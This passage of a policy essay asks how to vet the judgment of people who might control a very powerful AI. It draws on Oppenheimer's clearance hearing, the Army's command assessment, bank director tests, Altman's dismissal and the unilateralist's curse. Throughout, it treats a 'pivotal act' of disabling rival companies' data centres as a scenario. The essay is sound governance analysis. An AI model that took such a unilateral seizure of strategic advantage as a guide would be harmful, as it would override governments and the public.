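| Chance of judging a plotter's strength correctly | 90% | 60% |
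| Chance that a plotter who looks strong is strong | 79% | 39% |
| Expected value of joining that plotter | +59 | −22 |
| Choice | Joins | Stays loyal |

Both viziers refuse plotters who look weak. The less able one also refuses those who look strong, because that vizier's impression of strength is too unreliable to justify the risk. With the able vizier, 27% of plots succeed, because 30% are strong and the vizier recognises 90% of those.

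Suppose surviving is worth 120 to a ruler with the able vizier, who governs better, and 108 to a ruler with the less able one, while being overthrown is worth 0. At a 20% chance of a plot, the able vizier is worth (1 − 0.2 × 0.27) × 120, or about 114, so the ruler should choose him. At 50%, he is worth only about 104, and the ruler should choose the less able vizier. The better choice changes when the chance of a plot reaches about 37%. Egorov and Sonin likewise conclude that weak and vulnerable dictators are especially likely to sacrifice competence. Harsher punishment could keep the able vizier loyal, but in this example failure would have to be nearly four times as bad for him as success is good, and a vizier who already expects to be executed has little more to fear.

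Sonin himself calls this a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), useful for illustrating events but often impractical for precise forecasts. Other economists have modeled the same trade-off differently. In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016), subordinates choose how loyal to be, and an official who expects to do well under the next ruler has less reason to take risks for the current one.

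The model explains appointments better than it explains security clearances. An adjudicator has no position of power to lose, and so no reason to fear a brilliant applicant. But the head of an AI company who expected a boardroom revolt, or a president who expected a coup, would have reason to fear a brilliant candidate when choosing who could give the system orders. Gehlbach has been working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a model in which the subordinate can try to take the ruler's place. An engineer with direct access to a very powerful AI might be able to do that without an army.

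Loyalty to a leader is also different from integrity. A deputy who would do anything for the chief executive is the wrong person to have if the chief executive decides to keep the power. So leaders who choose their own teams may weaken both the judgment and the integrity that outsiders need from those teams.

### Filtered and unfiltered leaders

Gautam Mukunda, a political scientist who studies how organisations choose leaders, offers a more careful defence of the assumption that careers test competence. In his 2011 doctoral thesis, *The paths of glory*, he argues that long selection processes remove unusual candidates until the finalists are so alike that it hardly matters who wins. He calls leaders who come through such a process filtered. Unfiltered leaders have bypassed it, so they can differ greatly from the alternatives, and they tend to do either very well or very badly.

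He tested this on historians' rankings of American presidents. According to Fortune's *Does experience really count for leaders* (2012), he drew the line at eight years of experience, and unfiltered presidents made up seven of the top ten and eight of the bottom ten. KASU's *Decision Time* reports that he counted 19 of 40 presidents as unfiltered. If both refer to the same ranking, they imply this pattern:

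| | Top 10 | Middle 20 | Bottom 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered presidents (19) | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| Filtered presidents (21) | 3 | 16 | 2 |

About 42% of the unfiltered presidents ranked in the bottom ten, compared with about 10% of the filtered ones. Historians judge presidents largely by how things turned out, so some of these rankings must reflect luck. But luck alone is unlikely to have put so many unfiltered presidents at both ends of the rankings.

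Filtering sometimes works because colleagues have watched someone make decisions for years. Mukunda's *Picking Presidents* describes how Democratic leaders in 1944 expected Franklin Roosevelt to die in office and wanted to replace his vice president, Henry Wallace, whom they thought too sympathetic to the Soviet Union. They chose Harry Truman, a senator they knew and trusted. Wallace wrote in 1952 that he had been wrong about the Soviets. The party leaders also wanted to win an election, but they had assessed judgment fairly well without any formal test.

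Avoiding disaster matters more than brilliance in a controller, which seems to favor filtered leaders, but a filter selects people who suit the system as it is. James Buchanan, whom most historians consider the worst president, was the second most experienced man ever elected. Nobody could win his party's nomination without Southern support, so the process favored candidates willing to give the slave states what they wanted, and he did little as the Civil War approached.

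Filtered candidates are also likely to make the same mistakes as each other. Mukunda argues that Neville Chamberlain, a filtered prime minister, appeased Germany much as the other plausible prime ministers would have. Britain's policy changed when Winston Churchill, who was unfiltered, took over. A pivotal act might be a similar case, where everyone with a conventional career has learned the wrong lessons. Still, choosing unconventional people for that reason would be rash because, as Mukunda says, most unusual ideas are bad.

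His evidence from outside politics is weaker. The thesis finds that all eight of the dictators, soldiers, business leaders and scientists it examines were unfiltered. But he chose people already known for their great effect, so the sample couldn't include unfiltered leaders who had made no difference. O'Reilly's *Beyond Politics*, a chapter from his later book *Indispensable*, does cover both Jamie Dimon, who saved JPMorgan Chase, and Albert Dunlap, who destroyed the household appliance maker Sunbeam.

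### How far AI founders have been filtered

Mukunda counts chief executives as unfiltered if they came from outside the company or inherited the job. Founders seem to belong in the same group, because they get the job by creating it. Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Demis Hassabis (DeepMind), Elon Musk (xAI) and Mark Zuckerberg (Facebook, now Meta) all helped found their companies. No committee compared them with rivals over a long career before they took charge. Sundar Pichai is more filtered, because he had worked at Google for eleven years before he became its chief executive.

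Founders do pass other filters. Investors decide whether to fund them, talented people whether to work for them, and customers whether to buy their products. Hassabis has also spent more than a decade inside Google, where his superiors could see how he worked. These are real tests, but they mostly reward growth and technical progress. They also began after the founder had the job, so nobody was choosing among similar candidates.

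Venture capital is designed to tolerate terrible decisions. In Barking Up The Wrong Tree's *Gautam Mukunda of Harvard explains the secret to being a better leader*, Mukunda says that an unfiltered leader makes sense if you are desperate, or if your losses are limited and your potential gains are infinite. He gives venture capital as an example. An investor can back twenty reckless founders, lose the money put into nineteen of them, and still make a fortune on the last. For an AI controller, the losses are enormous and the gains may be modest, such as a disaster that doesn't happen. A selection process that suits investors could therefore be close to the opposite of what everyone else needs when controllers are chosen.

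A long trial is especially valuable for candidates who make a strong first impression. Mukunda notes that narcissists often seem extraordinary at first but usually fail as leaders eventually. Investors who decide after a few meetings may not notice the narcissism, but employees who have worked for a founder for ten years probably would. Testers assessing a founder should therefore talk to former staff, including those who left on bad terms.

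### Testing bank directors

Some regulators do test competence directly. Since 2014 the European Central Bank has assessed the directors of the euro area's largest banks through what it calls fit-and-proper assessments. It uses five criteria:

- Experience: whether the person has the knowledge and practical background for the post.
- Reputation: whether criminal cases, regulatory findings or similar facts cast doubt on the person.
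- Conflicts of interest and independence of mind: whether the person can resist both outside interests and pressure from colleagues.
- Time commitment: whether the person has enough hours for the job.
- Collective suitability: whether the board as a whole has the skills it needs.

The criteria on reputation and conflicts of interest resemble the American guidelines, but the others go further. Under the central bank's guide, supervisors presume that a new chief executive has enough experience after ten years of recent work in banking or finance, much of it in senior posts. They look more closely at anyone who has less, and interview some candidates. To assess independence of mind, they consider whether a director would challenge a bad proposal and resist groupthink. The European guidelines that banks follow in their own assessments also list judgement as a skill, and describe it as the ability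 to weigh information and courses of action and reach a logical conclusion.

Experience is the easiest of these to verify, but Sackett and colleagues found that it hardly predicts job performance. A minimum requirement may still be useful because it excludes complete novices, whom the studies they combined mostly didn't cover. Independence of mind is closer to what matters, but a candidate can easily say in an interview that they welcome disagreement. Supervisors would learn more from the minutes of earlier board meetings, which might show whether the candidate ever opposed a popular plan.

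A regulator can also approve someone who is plainly unsuitable. British regulators, who run a similar system, accepted Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, as chairman of the Co-operative Bank in 2010. Three years later, after the bank had discovered a £1.5 billion shortfall in its capital, he told a parliamentary committee that it had about £3 billion in assets, when it actually had about £47 billion.

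Bank supervisors know roughly what to look for. They have seen hundreds of banks fail, often because of reckless lending or reliance on short-term borrowing, and can ask a candidate about both. Assessors of AI controllers would have no failed pivotal acts to learn from. They could still copy the practices that don't depend on such knowledge, such as checking for conflicts of interest, asking for evidence of dissent, and assessing the whole group that would make the decision. Assessing the group seems particularly sensible for a dozen people who would all be under the same pressure.

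### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had more reason than most to think about judgment, because its duty was to ensure that advanced AI benefited humanity. When it dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, it said he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its ability to carry out its responsibilities. In that announcement, the board complained about Altman's honesty but didn't claim that he had made bad decisions about AI.

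Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. These accusations are easier to investigate than a claim that someone has poor judgment, because an investigator can compare what Altman told the directors with the documents.

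Candour also matters indirectly for judgment, because a board can only assess a chief executive's decisions if it knows what they were and what information they were based on. If the directors' account is right, they couldn't have judged Altman's decisions fairly.

After Altman's return, a new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review his dismissal. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They concluded that the old board had the right to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it. The new board expressed full confidence in him. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed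 the evidence about his honesty.

The review was an inquiry into a dismissal, and nothing in the summary suggests that the lawyers examined how well Altman weighs risks, whether he changes his mind when the evidence changes, or what he would do with a decisive strategic advantage. We can learn more from it about the judgment of the old directors. They acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond, and did not expect the dismissal to destabilise the company. They may have been right about his candour and still badly misjudged how employees and investors would react, and a controller could misjudge governments in the same way.

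### Vetting of AI leaders today

Since then, most attempts to reform AI companies have focused on governance and procedures, and the companies' leaders still face little personal vetting. The European Union's AI Act and California's 2025 law on frontier AI both impose duties on developers, but neither requires a chief executive to pass an assessment like the European Central Bank's. Boards can question a leader's judgment at any time, but Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta and could replace directors who did.

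Some executives and engineers need a clearance because their companies do classified work, and they face the same thirteen guidelines as everyone else. In 2018 Musk, whose company SpaceX launches military satellites, smoked marijuana on a podcast, and Bloomberg reported the following March that the Pentagon was reviewing his clearance as a result. The guidelines gave officials a clear reason to ask about the marijuana, but would give them no comparable reason to ask how he would decide whether to shut down a rival's AI. A president who made that decision instead would not need a clearance.

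## Two official attempts to assess judgment, in 1954 and from 2019 to 2025

American officials have sometimes tried to assess judgment as well as loyalty and honesty. In 1954, a security board considered how wisely the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had advised the government. From 2019, the US Army put each officer it was considering for command through several days of tests.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

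Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. After the war he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. In October 1949, soon after the Soviet Union's first atomic test, the committee advised against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Three months later President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. In December 1953 President Eisenhower suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, and in April 1954 a three-member board began hearing evidence on whether to restore it.

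Gordon Gray, a university president and former Secretary of the Army, chaired the panel. The other members were Thomas Morgan, a retired businessman, and Ward Evans, a chemist. According to Time's *A Matter of Character*, the majority, Gray and Morgan, cleared Oppenheimer of any present disloyalty and praised his unusual ability to keep secrets. They still voted against him, citing his disregard for the security system, his susceptibility to influence, and conduct over the hydrogen bomb that they found "sufficiently disturbing" to raise a doubt about using him again.

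That last reason came closest to a finding about judgment. The board accepted that after Truman's decision, Oppenheimer had neither openly opposed the project nor refused to cooperate. But according to Time, the board held that his well-known earlier opposition had put off recruits, and that the work would have gone faster with his enthusiastic support. The majority also worried that he had used his influence in ways not necessarily related to "the strongest offensive military interests of the country".

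*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, a detailed history of the case, helps to explain that phrase. Oppenheimer had worked with groups that favoured small battlefield weapons and better air defences, which annoyed Air Force officials who wanted bigger bombs and long-range aircraft to carry them. He and his critics disagreed, among other things, about whether America needed the strongest possible offence, and the majority used his critics' answer as the standard for judging him.

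Edward Teller, the physicist who had pushed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, separated loyalty from judgment more carefully. In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he said he had always assumed that Oppenheimer was loyal, but would prefer to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". Gray then asked whether clearing Oppenheimer would endanger the country. Teller replied that he saw no reason to deny clearance as far as intent went. But if the question was one of "wisdom and judgment", as shown by what Oppenheimer had done since 1945, he thought it wiser not to grant it (Wellerstein, 2012, *Edward Teller on “Loyalty” (1948)*).

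Teller admitted that this was only a belief, with no expertise behind it. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports his main complaint, that the United States could have had the hydrogen bomb about four years earlier if people like Oppenheimer had given the work moral support. Even if that is true, it shows bad judgment only if having the bomb earlier would have been good. Another witness told the board that Oppenheimer had shown "exceedingly poor judgment", because the Soviet Union might have got the weapon first. Time quotes this witness as adding that he had told Oppenheimer so as soon as he heard of Oppenheimer's opposition, which means he had made up his mind before he could see how the advice turned out.

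Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, doubts that Teller's testimony changed the result. It filled 18 of the transcript's 992 pages, and he thinks Oppenheimer did himself more harm by giving inconsistent answers. Wellerstein also found a 1948 letter in which Teller worried that loyalty investigators would judge people by what they read and whom they knew. Many years later, in *Testifying and the repercussions*, Teller said he regretted going beyond the question of Oppenheimer's intentions to say that he would prefer other hands.

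### One result and several reasons

On 29 June 1954 the AEC's five commissioners voted four to one to deny Oppenheimer's clearance, but they did not adopt the board's reasoning. In its main opinion, the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) cited "fundamental defects" in his character. The strongest example dated from 1943, when a friend sounded him out about passing secrets to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but later lied to an Army intelligence officer about the approach to protect his friend. The Commission also criticised him for continuing the friendship.

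The commissioners added that neither they nor Gray's board had attached importance to Oppenheimer's views on the hydrogen bomb. That is hard to reconcile with what the board wrote. It found that he had neither obstructed the project nor refused to help, which left little conduct to object to except a lack of enthusiasm. This weakens the defense its supporters could offer, that the board objected to his conduct and not his opinions, though the majority did insist that nobody should be tried for an opinion.

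Two commissioners rejected bad judgment as a ground altogether. Henry Smyth, a physicist who personally disliked Oppenheimer, cast the only vote in his favour and called the majority's finding a "dangerous precedent". Smyth (1954) wrote in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* that the only question was whether Oppenheimer might reveal secrets, deliberately or by accident. Officials had watched Oppenheimer for much of the previous eleven years, and there was no sign that he had ever revealed any.

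Thomas Murray voted with the majority but gave his own reasons in a separate opinion (Murray 1954). He thought events had proved Oppenheimer wrong about the bomb and that Oppenheimer's advice might have harmed American security. Even so, he held that it would be "unwise, unjust, and dangerous" to treat someone as a security risk for errors of judgment, especially in complicated situations. He then defined loyalty as obedience to the security rules and concluded that Oppenheimer was disloyal, which nobody on Gray's board had believed.

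| Who | Restore the clearance? | Main reason | Role of the hydrogen bomb advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gray and Morgan (board) | No | Disregard for security, susceptibility to influence, conduct over the bomb | Counted against him |
| Evans (board) | Yes | Loyal, and less of a risk than when officials cleared him in 1947 | None |
| Kenneth Nichols (AEC general manager) | No | Communist ties and untruthfulness | Used only to test his truthfulness |
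| Strauss, Campbell and Zuckert (AEC) | No | Defects of character and communist friends | None, by their own account |
| Murray (AEC) | No | Disobedience to security rules | None |
| Smyth (AEC) | Yes | Had never revealed a secret | None |

As the case moved up, officials replaced a finding about wisdom with findings about lies and friendships, which are much easier to document. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* suggests that they were also responding to scientists' anger at the board's report. Evans came closest to assessing judgment itself. He wrote that Oppenheimer's judgment had been "bad in some cases, and most excellent in others" and had improved since 1947, but he did not explain how he reached this conclusion.

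Murray and Smyth's principle makes sense for an adviser. A government that distrusts an adviser's judgment can stop asking for advice without calling the adviser a security risk. Gray and Morgan said they might have recommended this if the regulations had given them more freedom. The principle makes less sense for a controller, because nobody can avoid the consequences of a controller's bad judgment by declining to consult the controller. Somebody therefore has to consider that judgment beforehand.

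In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the 1954 decision because the AEC had broken its own rules in ways that affected the fairness of the proceeding. She did not address whether Oppenheimer deserved the clearance, so there is still no official finding on whether his judgment was good.

### Bad judgment or disagreement

Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, had lobbied for the hydrogen bomb and held a grudge against Oppenheimer, who had humiliated him at a congressional hearing in 1949. According to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Strauss chose the board's members largely because he thought they would decide against Oppenheimer. He arranged for them to spend a week studying the files with the AEC's lawyer, without Oppenheimer's lawyers present, and the FBI gave him reports of what those lawyers were saying in private. He later voted on the case himself.

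Fairer procedures would have removed some of this bias but would not have changed the subject of the dispute. The critic Diana Trilling estimated in *The Oppenheimer Case* (*Partisan Review*, 1954) that about two-thirds of the transcript concerned a disagreement over policy. Nearly everyone qualified to judge Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb had already taken a side.

The Council of the American Physical Society made a related protest that June, which the American Institute of Physics printed in its magazine. The council pointed out that many people of undoubted loyalty and competence had shared Oppenheimer's views. It warned that if the government later punishes advisers for unpopular recommendations, they will be tempted to give advice that is "politically safe rather than technically valid". The society's president, Hans Bethe, had argued against building the bomb, so the protesters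 had a stake in the policy too, but their warning doesn't depend on who was right about the bomb.

Candidates to control an AI might likewise pretend to share their assessors' views. They might praise caution to assessors who favour a pause in AI development, or speed to those who fear a foreign rival.

Agreement with an assessor is weak evidence of good judgment even when candidates answer sincerely. Suppose, as before, that good judges are right 70% of the time and poor judges 50%, and that a candidate is equally likely to be either. An assessor who is also right 70% of the time asks one yes-or-no question and passes anyone who gives the same answer as the assessor. If their errors are independent, the assessor agrees with a good judge 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) and with a poor judge 50% of the time. Agreement therefore raises the probability that the candidate is a good judge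 from 50% to only about 54%. On a question that divides the best-informed people evenly, the assessor may be right no more than half the time, and agreement would then be no evidence of good judgment.

Waiting for the outcome doesn't always help in assessing someone's judgment. Oppenheimer had argued, among other things, that a hydrogen bomb programme would drain resources from ordinary atomic weapons. Time magazine observed that this did not happen, though no physicist could have predicted it. Other opponents of the bomb had hoped that the Soviet Union might hold back if America did. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to build the Soviet weapon, later wrote that Stalin would not have done so. Sakharov was well placed to know, but his claim could not be tested because America did not hold back.

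### The Army's command assessment

The Army's programme avoided much of this trouble because it did not try to settle a dispute about policy. An American battalion has several hundred soldiers or more, and the lieutenant colonel who commands it greatly affects their lives. For decades, boards of senior officers chose these commanders from their personnel files, and a board member spent about 90 seconds on each file. The files consisted largely of reports by the candidates' superiors, so an officer who charmed superiors but bullied subordinates could look excellent.

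The Army began trying out a more thorough assessment in 2019. Everett Spain, a colonel and professor at West Point, described it the next year in the *Harvard Business Review* article *Reinventing the Leader Selection Process*. Candidates spent four days at Fort Knox in Kentucky, where they took a fitness test, wrote an essay, completed tests of thinking and personality, talked to a psychologist, and worked in small teams to get over outdoor obstacles. The Army had already surveyed people who had served beside or under the candidates.

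In the last stage of the assessment, a panel of senior officers interviewed each candidate through a curtain. This gave the panel less opportunity to favour a friend, or someone who simply looked like a commander. The panel used the interview and the candidate's other results to decide whether the candidate was ready to command. The curtain would have done little for Oppenheimer, because the dispute was over his opinions, which it would not have hidden.

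In early 2020, 750 officers attended and the Army selected 436 of them. The old method, which relied on files alone, would have passed over about 148 of those selected (34%). It would also have selected 25 officers whom the assessors found not ready for command.

These figures imply that the two methods agreed surprisingly little. If selection by file had produced the same number of commanders from the same 750 people, the two methods would have had about 288 choices in common. Two unrelated methods would have had about 253 in common by chance. The correlation between being chosen by one method and by the other is about 0.19. Promotion boards had already removed officers with weak files, which would reduce the correlation, but the Army's choice of method evidently mattered a great deal to an officer's career.

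Who commands changed a lot, but no public evidence shows that the new commanders were better. The Army could have checked whether commanders with higher scores later got better ratings from their soldiers, or whether fewer of them had to be removed for misconduct. It could also have checked whether more promising lieutenants stayed in the Army after serving under them. *The Battalion Commander Effect*, a 2021 article by Spain, Gautam Mukunda and Archie Bates, found that battalion commanders influence that decision. The Army has hundreds of battalions and changes their commanders every two years or so. If it couldn't produce a published answer with that many cases, validating a test for controllers will be much harder.

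Structured interviews and assessment centres help to predict job performance elsewhere, and the surveys added information that the files mostly lacked, which gives some reason for optimism. But the programme mainly tested whether someone could lead, communicate and treat people decently. An officer could do well on all three and still make a terrible decision in a situation the Army had never faced.

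### Made permanent, then cancelled

The programme also came under pressure from powerful people who disliked its results. In December 2024 the Army secretary, Christine Wormuth, dismissed General Charles Hamilton, who ran the command responsible for the Army's supplies. Investigators had found that he improperly tried to help a lieutenant colonel through the assessment after a panel had judged her not ready. Wormuth made the programme permanent in January 2025, shortly before she left office. The Army cancelled it later that year, under new leadership.

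Critics pointed to the number of officers who didn't want to take part. Press reports in 2025 said that about half of those eligible for command had opted out of consideration. Critics also doubted that a few days at Fort Knox could reveal more than superiors had seen in nearly twenty years, and thought that demanding officers could do badly in anonymous surveys because they were unpopular. Supporters replied that bad leaders work hardest at impressing their superiors, and that subordinates see things that aren't recorded in an officer's files.

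Some officers may have opted out because they expected poor reviews from their subordinates, in which case the programme was working even before the assessments in Kentucky. Others may have been excellent officers who didn't want to move their families again, which would have kept them from command under the old system too. Nobody can tell whether the opt-outs count for or against the assessment without knowing how good those officers were.

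They did leave the Army fewer candidates to choose from. Suppose assessment scores correlate at 0.4 with how well people command. If the Army takes the top 58% of candidates, as it did in 2020, the average commander is 0.27 standard deviations better at commanding than the average candidate. With twice as many equally good candidates for the same posts, the gain would be 0.47. The problem would be worse for a test of AI controllers, because the founder of an AI company could refuse the test and still run the company, whereas an officer who skips the assessment gives up the chance to command.

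Even in the Army, people disagree about what makes a bad leader. In September 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told generals and admirals that the Pentagon would review its definition of "toxic" leadership, because he thought the word was being used against officers who merely enforced high standards. Both sides would agree that a commander who steals or hits soldiers is unfit, but they disagree about one who shouts. Subordinates will rate such an officer poorly in surveys whether the shouting is abuse or discipline.

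### Expertise and authority

Even if testers solved all these problems and found the person with the best judgment in the world, the philosopher David Estlund would deny that this gave the person any right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he discusses epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. The argument for it has three steps: some political decisions are better than others, some people know better than the rest which these are, and those people should therefore be in charge. Estlund is willing to grant the first two steps but rejects the third, asking "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor, for example, may know exactly what a patient should eat but can't order the patient to eat it.

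Estlund needs a further principle to show why the experts' knowledge isn't enough. He holds that nobody has authority over others unless the justification for it is acceptable to every qualified point of view, where "qualified" excludes views that are plainly mad or vicious. Because reasonable people disagree about who the political experts are, someone could reasonably object to choosing any particular rulers for their wisdom, even if the choice was correct.

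He adds that a group chosen for its knowledge might share a bias that cancels out the benefit of that knowledge. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes, but educated people in his day were also mostly rich and male, and might have had blind spots that no examination would detect. People who score well on tests of judgment about AI might likewise come mostly from a few universities and companies in California. If they all underestimated how foreign governments would react to an attack on data centres, a test written by people like them wouldn't reveal the mistake.

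An emergency might give someone authority without consent. Estlund gives the example of a flight attendant who is trying to save the injured after a plane crash and orders a passenger to help. He thinks the passenger has to obey, because refusing to accept the attendant's authority would itself be wrong. A controller might claim the same authority when a dangerous AI is weeks away. But before a pivotal act, reasonable people might dispute whether there was an emergency at all, whereas everyone at the crash can see the injured. The controller's power might also never end, while the attendant wants help for only a few minutes.

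Critics of Estlund argue that much depends on whom he counts as qualified. If he counts nearly everyone, hardly any arrangement will be acceptable to them all, and if he counts only sensible people, somebody has to decide who is sensible. That seems a fair criticism of the general theory, but it does less to help an AI company that has appointed its own controller, because most governments and probably most of the company's own customers would object.

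Estlund's objection concerns what a good score entitles someone to, so testing can still be useful. An elected government could require candidates to pass a test, choose among those who passed, and keep the power to dismiss the person it chose. The controller's authority would then come from the government, and the test would exclude people whom hardly anyone should want in the job. People could reasonably disagree about where to set the pass mark, and they could debate it in the legislature, as they do the qualifications for other dangerous jobs.

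### Standards that opponents could share

The test would still need standards acceptable to people who disagree about policy. Estlund hints at where to find them by listing disasters that everyone has reason to want a government to avoid: war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide. Teller and Oppenheimer both wanted to prevent a nuclear war, but they disagreed about whether the hydrogen bomb would make one less likely. Their disagreement was about means, so assessors from both sides could have examined how well each man had thought about the question without first agreeing on the answer.

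The record of the hearing contains several facts that such assessors could have used.

- Forecasts. In October 1949 Oppenheimer's committee gave a concerted effort a "better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years. The United States tested one in November 1952, about three years later.
- Changing his mind. As Time reports, the board noted that he had doubted the feasibility of the work then under way until the late spring of 1951. The design that scientists had been pursuing did in fact have serious problems. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better one early that year, and Oppenheimer accepted that it would work.
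- Passing on dissent. Glenn Seaborg, a committee member who was abroad, had written to him before the 1949 meeting that he could not conclude that the country should not go ahead. Oppenheimer's report to the AEC didn't mention this. In his defence, Smyth pointed out that Seaborg's letter warned of more questions than answers and that Seaborg raised no objection at the next meeting.
- Candour about his own past. He told the board that he had opposed only a crash programme. It found that he had agreed in writing in 1949 that the weapon "should never be produced".

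Oppenheimer does well on the first two and less well on the others. A supporter and an opponent of the bomb might weigh Seaborg's letter differently, but both should want an adviser to report that a colleague disagrees, especially when they disagree with the adviser themselves.

Assessors could apply the same standards to the head of an AI company. They could ask whether the person said how likely a plan was to work before trying it, whether they have ever dropped a project because of new evidence, and whether the board heard about it when an engineer objected. To reduce the risk of bias, people who want to slow AI down and people who want to speed it up could each choose half the assessors, and the panel could record a fault only if members from both halves recognised it. This panel would miss some real faults, but either side would struggle to use it to remove an opponent.

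It would also leave a large part of the question unanswered. Judging in this way, the panel might have found Teller and Oppenheimer both fit to advise a president, or both unfit, but it could not have said which of them was right about the bomb. In 1950 the decision about the bomb fell to Truman, who had the authority to make it because he had won an election, and nobody had tested his judgment about thermonuclear weapons either.

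## Reviewing the institution instead of the person

Nobody had tested Truman's judgment about the hydrogen bomb, but someone could have examined how the advice reached him. Did he hear that Seaborg had not been ready to rule the weapon out? Had anyone without a stake in the project estimated its cost, or written down what evidence should change the decision? Such questions make up an institutional design review, which assesses how an organisation makes decisions rather than who makes them. Even if nobody can certify that a controller judges well, reviewers may be able to establish that the controller has to hear objections, use more than one source of evidence and get somebody else's agreement.

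For the dozen people deciding whether to disable their rivals' data centres, reviewers could inspect six things:

- Independent analysis. Do at least two groups estimate how close and careless the rivals are before seeing each other's answers?
- Protected dissent. Has anyone told the leaders that a favourite plan would fail, and kept their job?
- Vetoes. Who can stop the order, and could the chief executive dismiss that person the same afternoon?
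- Reversibility. Does the plan start with steps the team can undo, such as a private warning to the rivals?
- Written reasons. Before acting, does the team record its probabilities, the options it rejected and what would change its mind?
- Rehearsals. Have the people who would give the order practised calling it off halfway?

Reviewers could check most of this from documents and interviews, and could test a veto by staging a drill. They would have plenty of material, because a company that will decide about a pivotal act only once makes dozens of smaller decisions through the same process. People who disagree about AI policy could often agree on the answers.

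Reviewers would be relying on a common assumption in decision research, described in *Competence and Quality in Real-Life Decision Making*, that good processes tend to produce good decisions on average and in the long run. For a single pivotal act, a good process could at most improve the odds of a good decision.

### How much a group helps

Suppose three people each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. All three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right another 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority does worse than any one of them and is right only 35% of the time.

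Shared errors reduce the gain. Suppose that in a fifth of cases everyone relies on the same misleading report and gets the answer wrong, and that in the other cases each person is right 87.5% of the time. Each person is still right 70% of the time overall, but a group of any size can be right at most 80% of the time.

| People voting | Each right 70%, independent errors | Each right 70%, shared report | Each right 40%, independent errors |
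| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% | 35% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% | 25% |

Going from three people to eleven adds about 14 percentage points when errors are independent, but only about 3 when everyone reads the same report. A dozen colleagues at one AI company, with the same briefings and shares in the firm, are probably closer to the second case. Reviewers should therefore care more about where each person's information comes from than about the size of the group.

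The 40% column is a bigger problem for the whole proposal. A larger group helps only if its members are right more than half the time, so adding voters doesn't spare reviewers from assessing individual judgment. Nobody knows which column applies to an unprecedented decision.

### When anyone can act alone

Groups do much worse when any one member can act alone. Suppose five AI companies could each carry out the same pivotal act, which would do more harm than good. If each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the five held a binding majority vote instead, the chance would be 0.9%.

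*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how good-faith error can cause harm even when everyone involved wants only the common good and nobody is biased. The actor who most overestimates the benefits is the one who acts, which the paper calls the unilateralist's curse. In its model, each actor sees the true value of the act plus a random error. When the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single actor would go ahead about 16% of the time, but with four actors the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

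Actors who understand the curse can correct for it without talking to each other. Each asks what the act is probably worth if everyone else has considered it and held back. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, a lone actor should go ahead whenever the benefit looks positive, but one of four should wait until the estimate is a standard deviation above zero. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do such calculations reliably, so they also suggest simpler rules, such as obeying existing laws or holding a vote. American microbiologists similarly stopped recombinant DNA research in 1974 until they could discuss the dangers together, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following February.

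Reviewing a single company would not deal with this problem. The company might have excellent procedures and a 10% error rate, and still be only one of five companies that could each make a mistake. But a reviewer could fairly easily ask whether the company's leaders had treated their competitors' restraint as evidence.

Choosing the voters is harder. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who could have developed the ability but thought the act was a bad idea. Researchers who refused to build advanced AI because they thought it too dangerous would have no vote on how to use it.

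Vetoes produce the same problem in reverse. If any of five people can block a good action, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly doing so, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. A company that gives everyone a veto therefore makes waiting its default, which is sensible only if waiting is usually safer. Requiring three of the five to agree protects against both kinds of error.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone have mostly done the world good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record is unclear, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought that leaking them was wrong. But they suspect that successful mavericks are easier to remember. Even if the objection is right about history, the world survived the mistakes of those who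 were wrong, and it might not survive a mistaken pivotal act.

### Making people answer for how they decide

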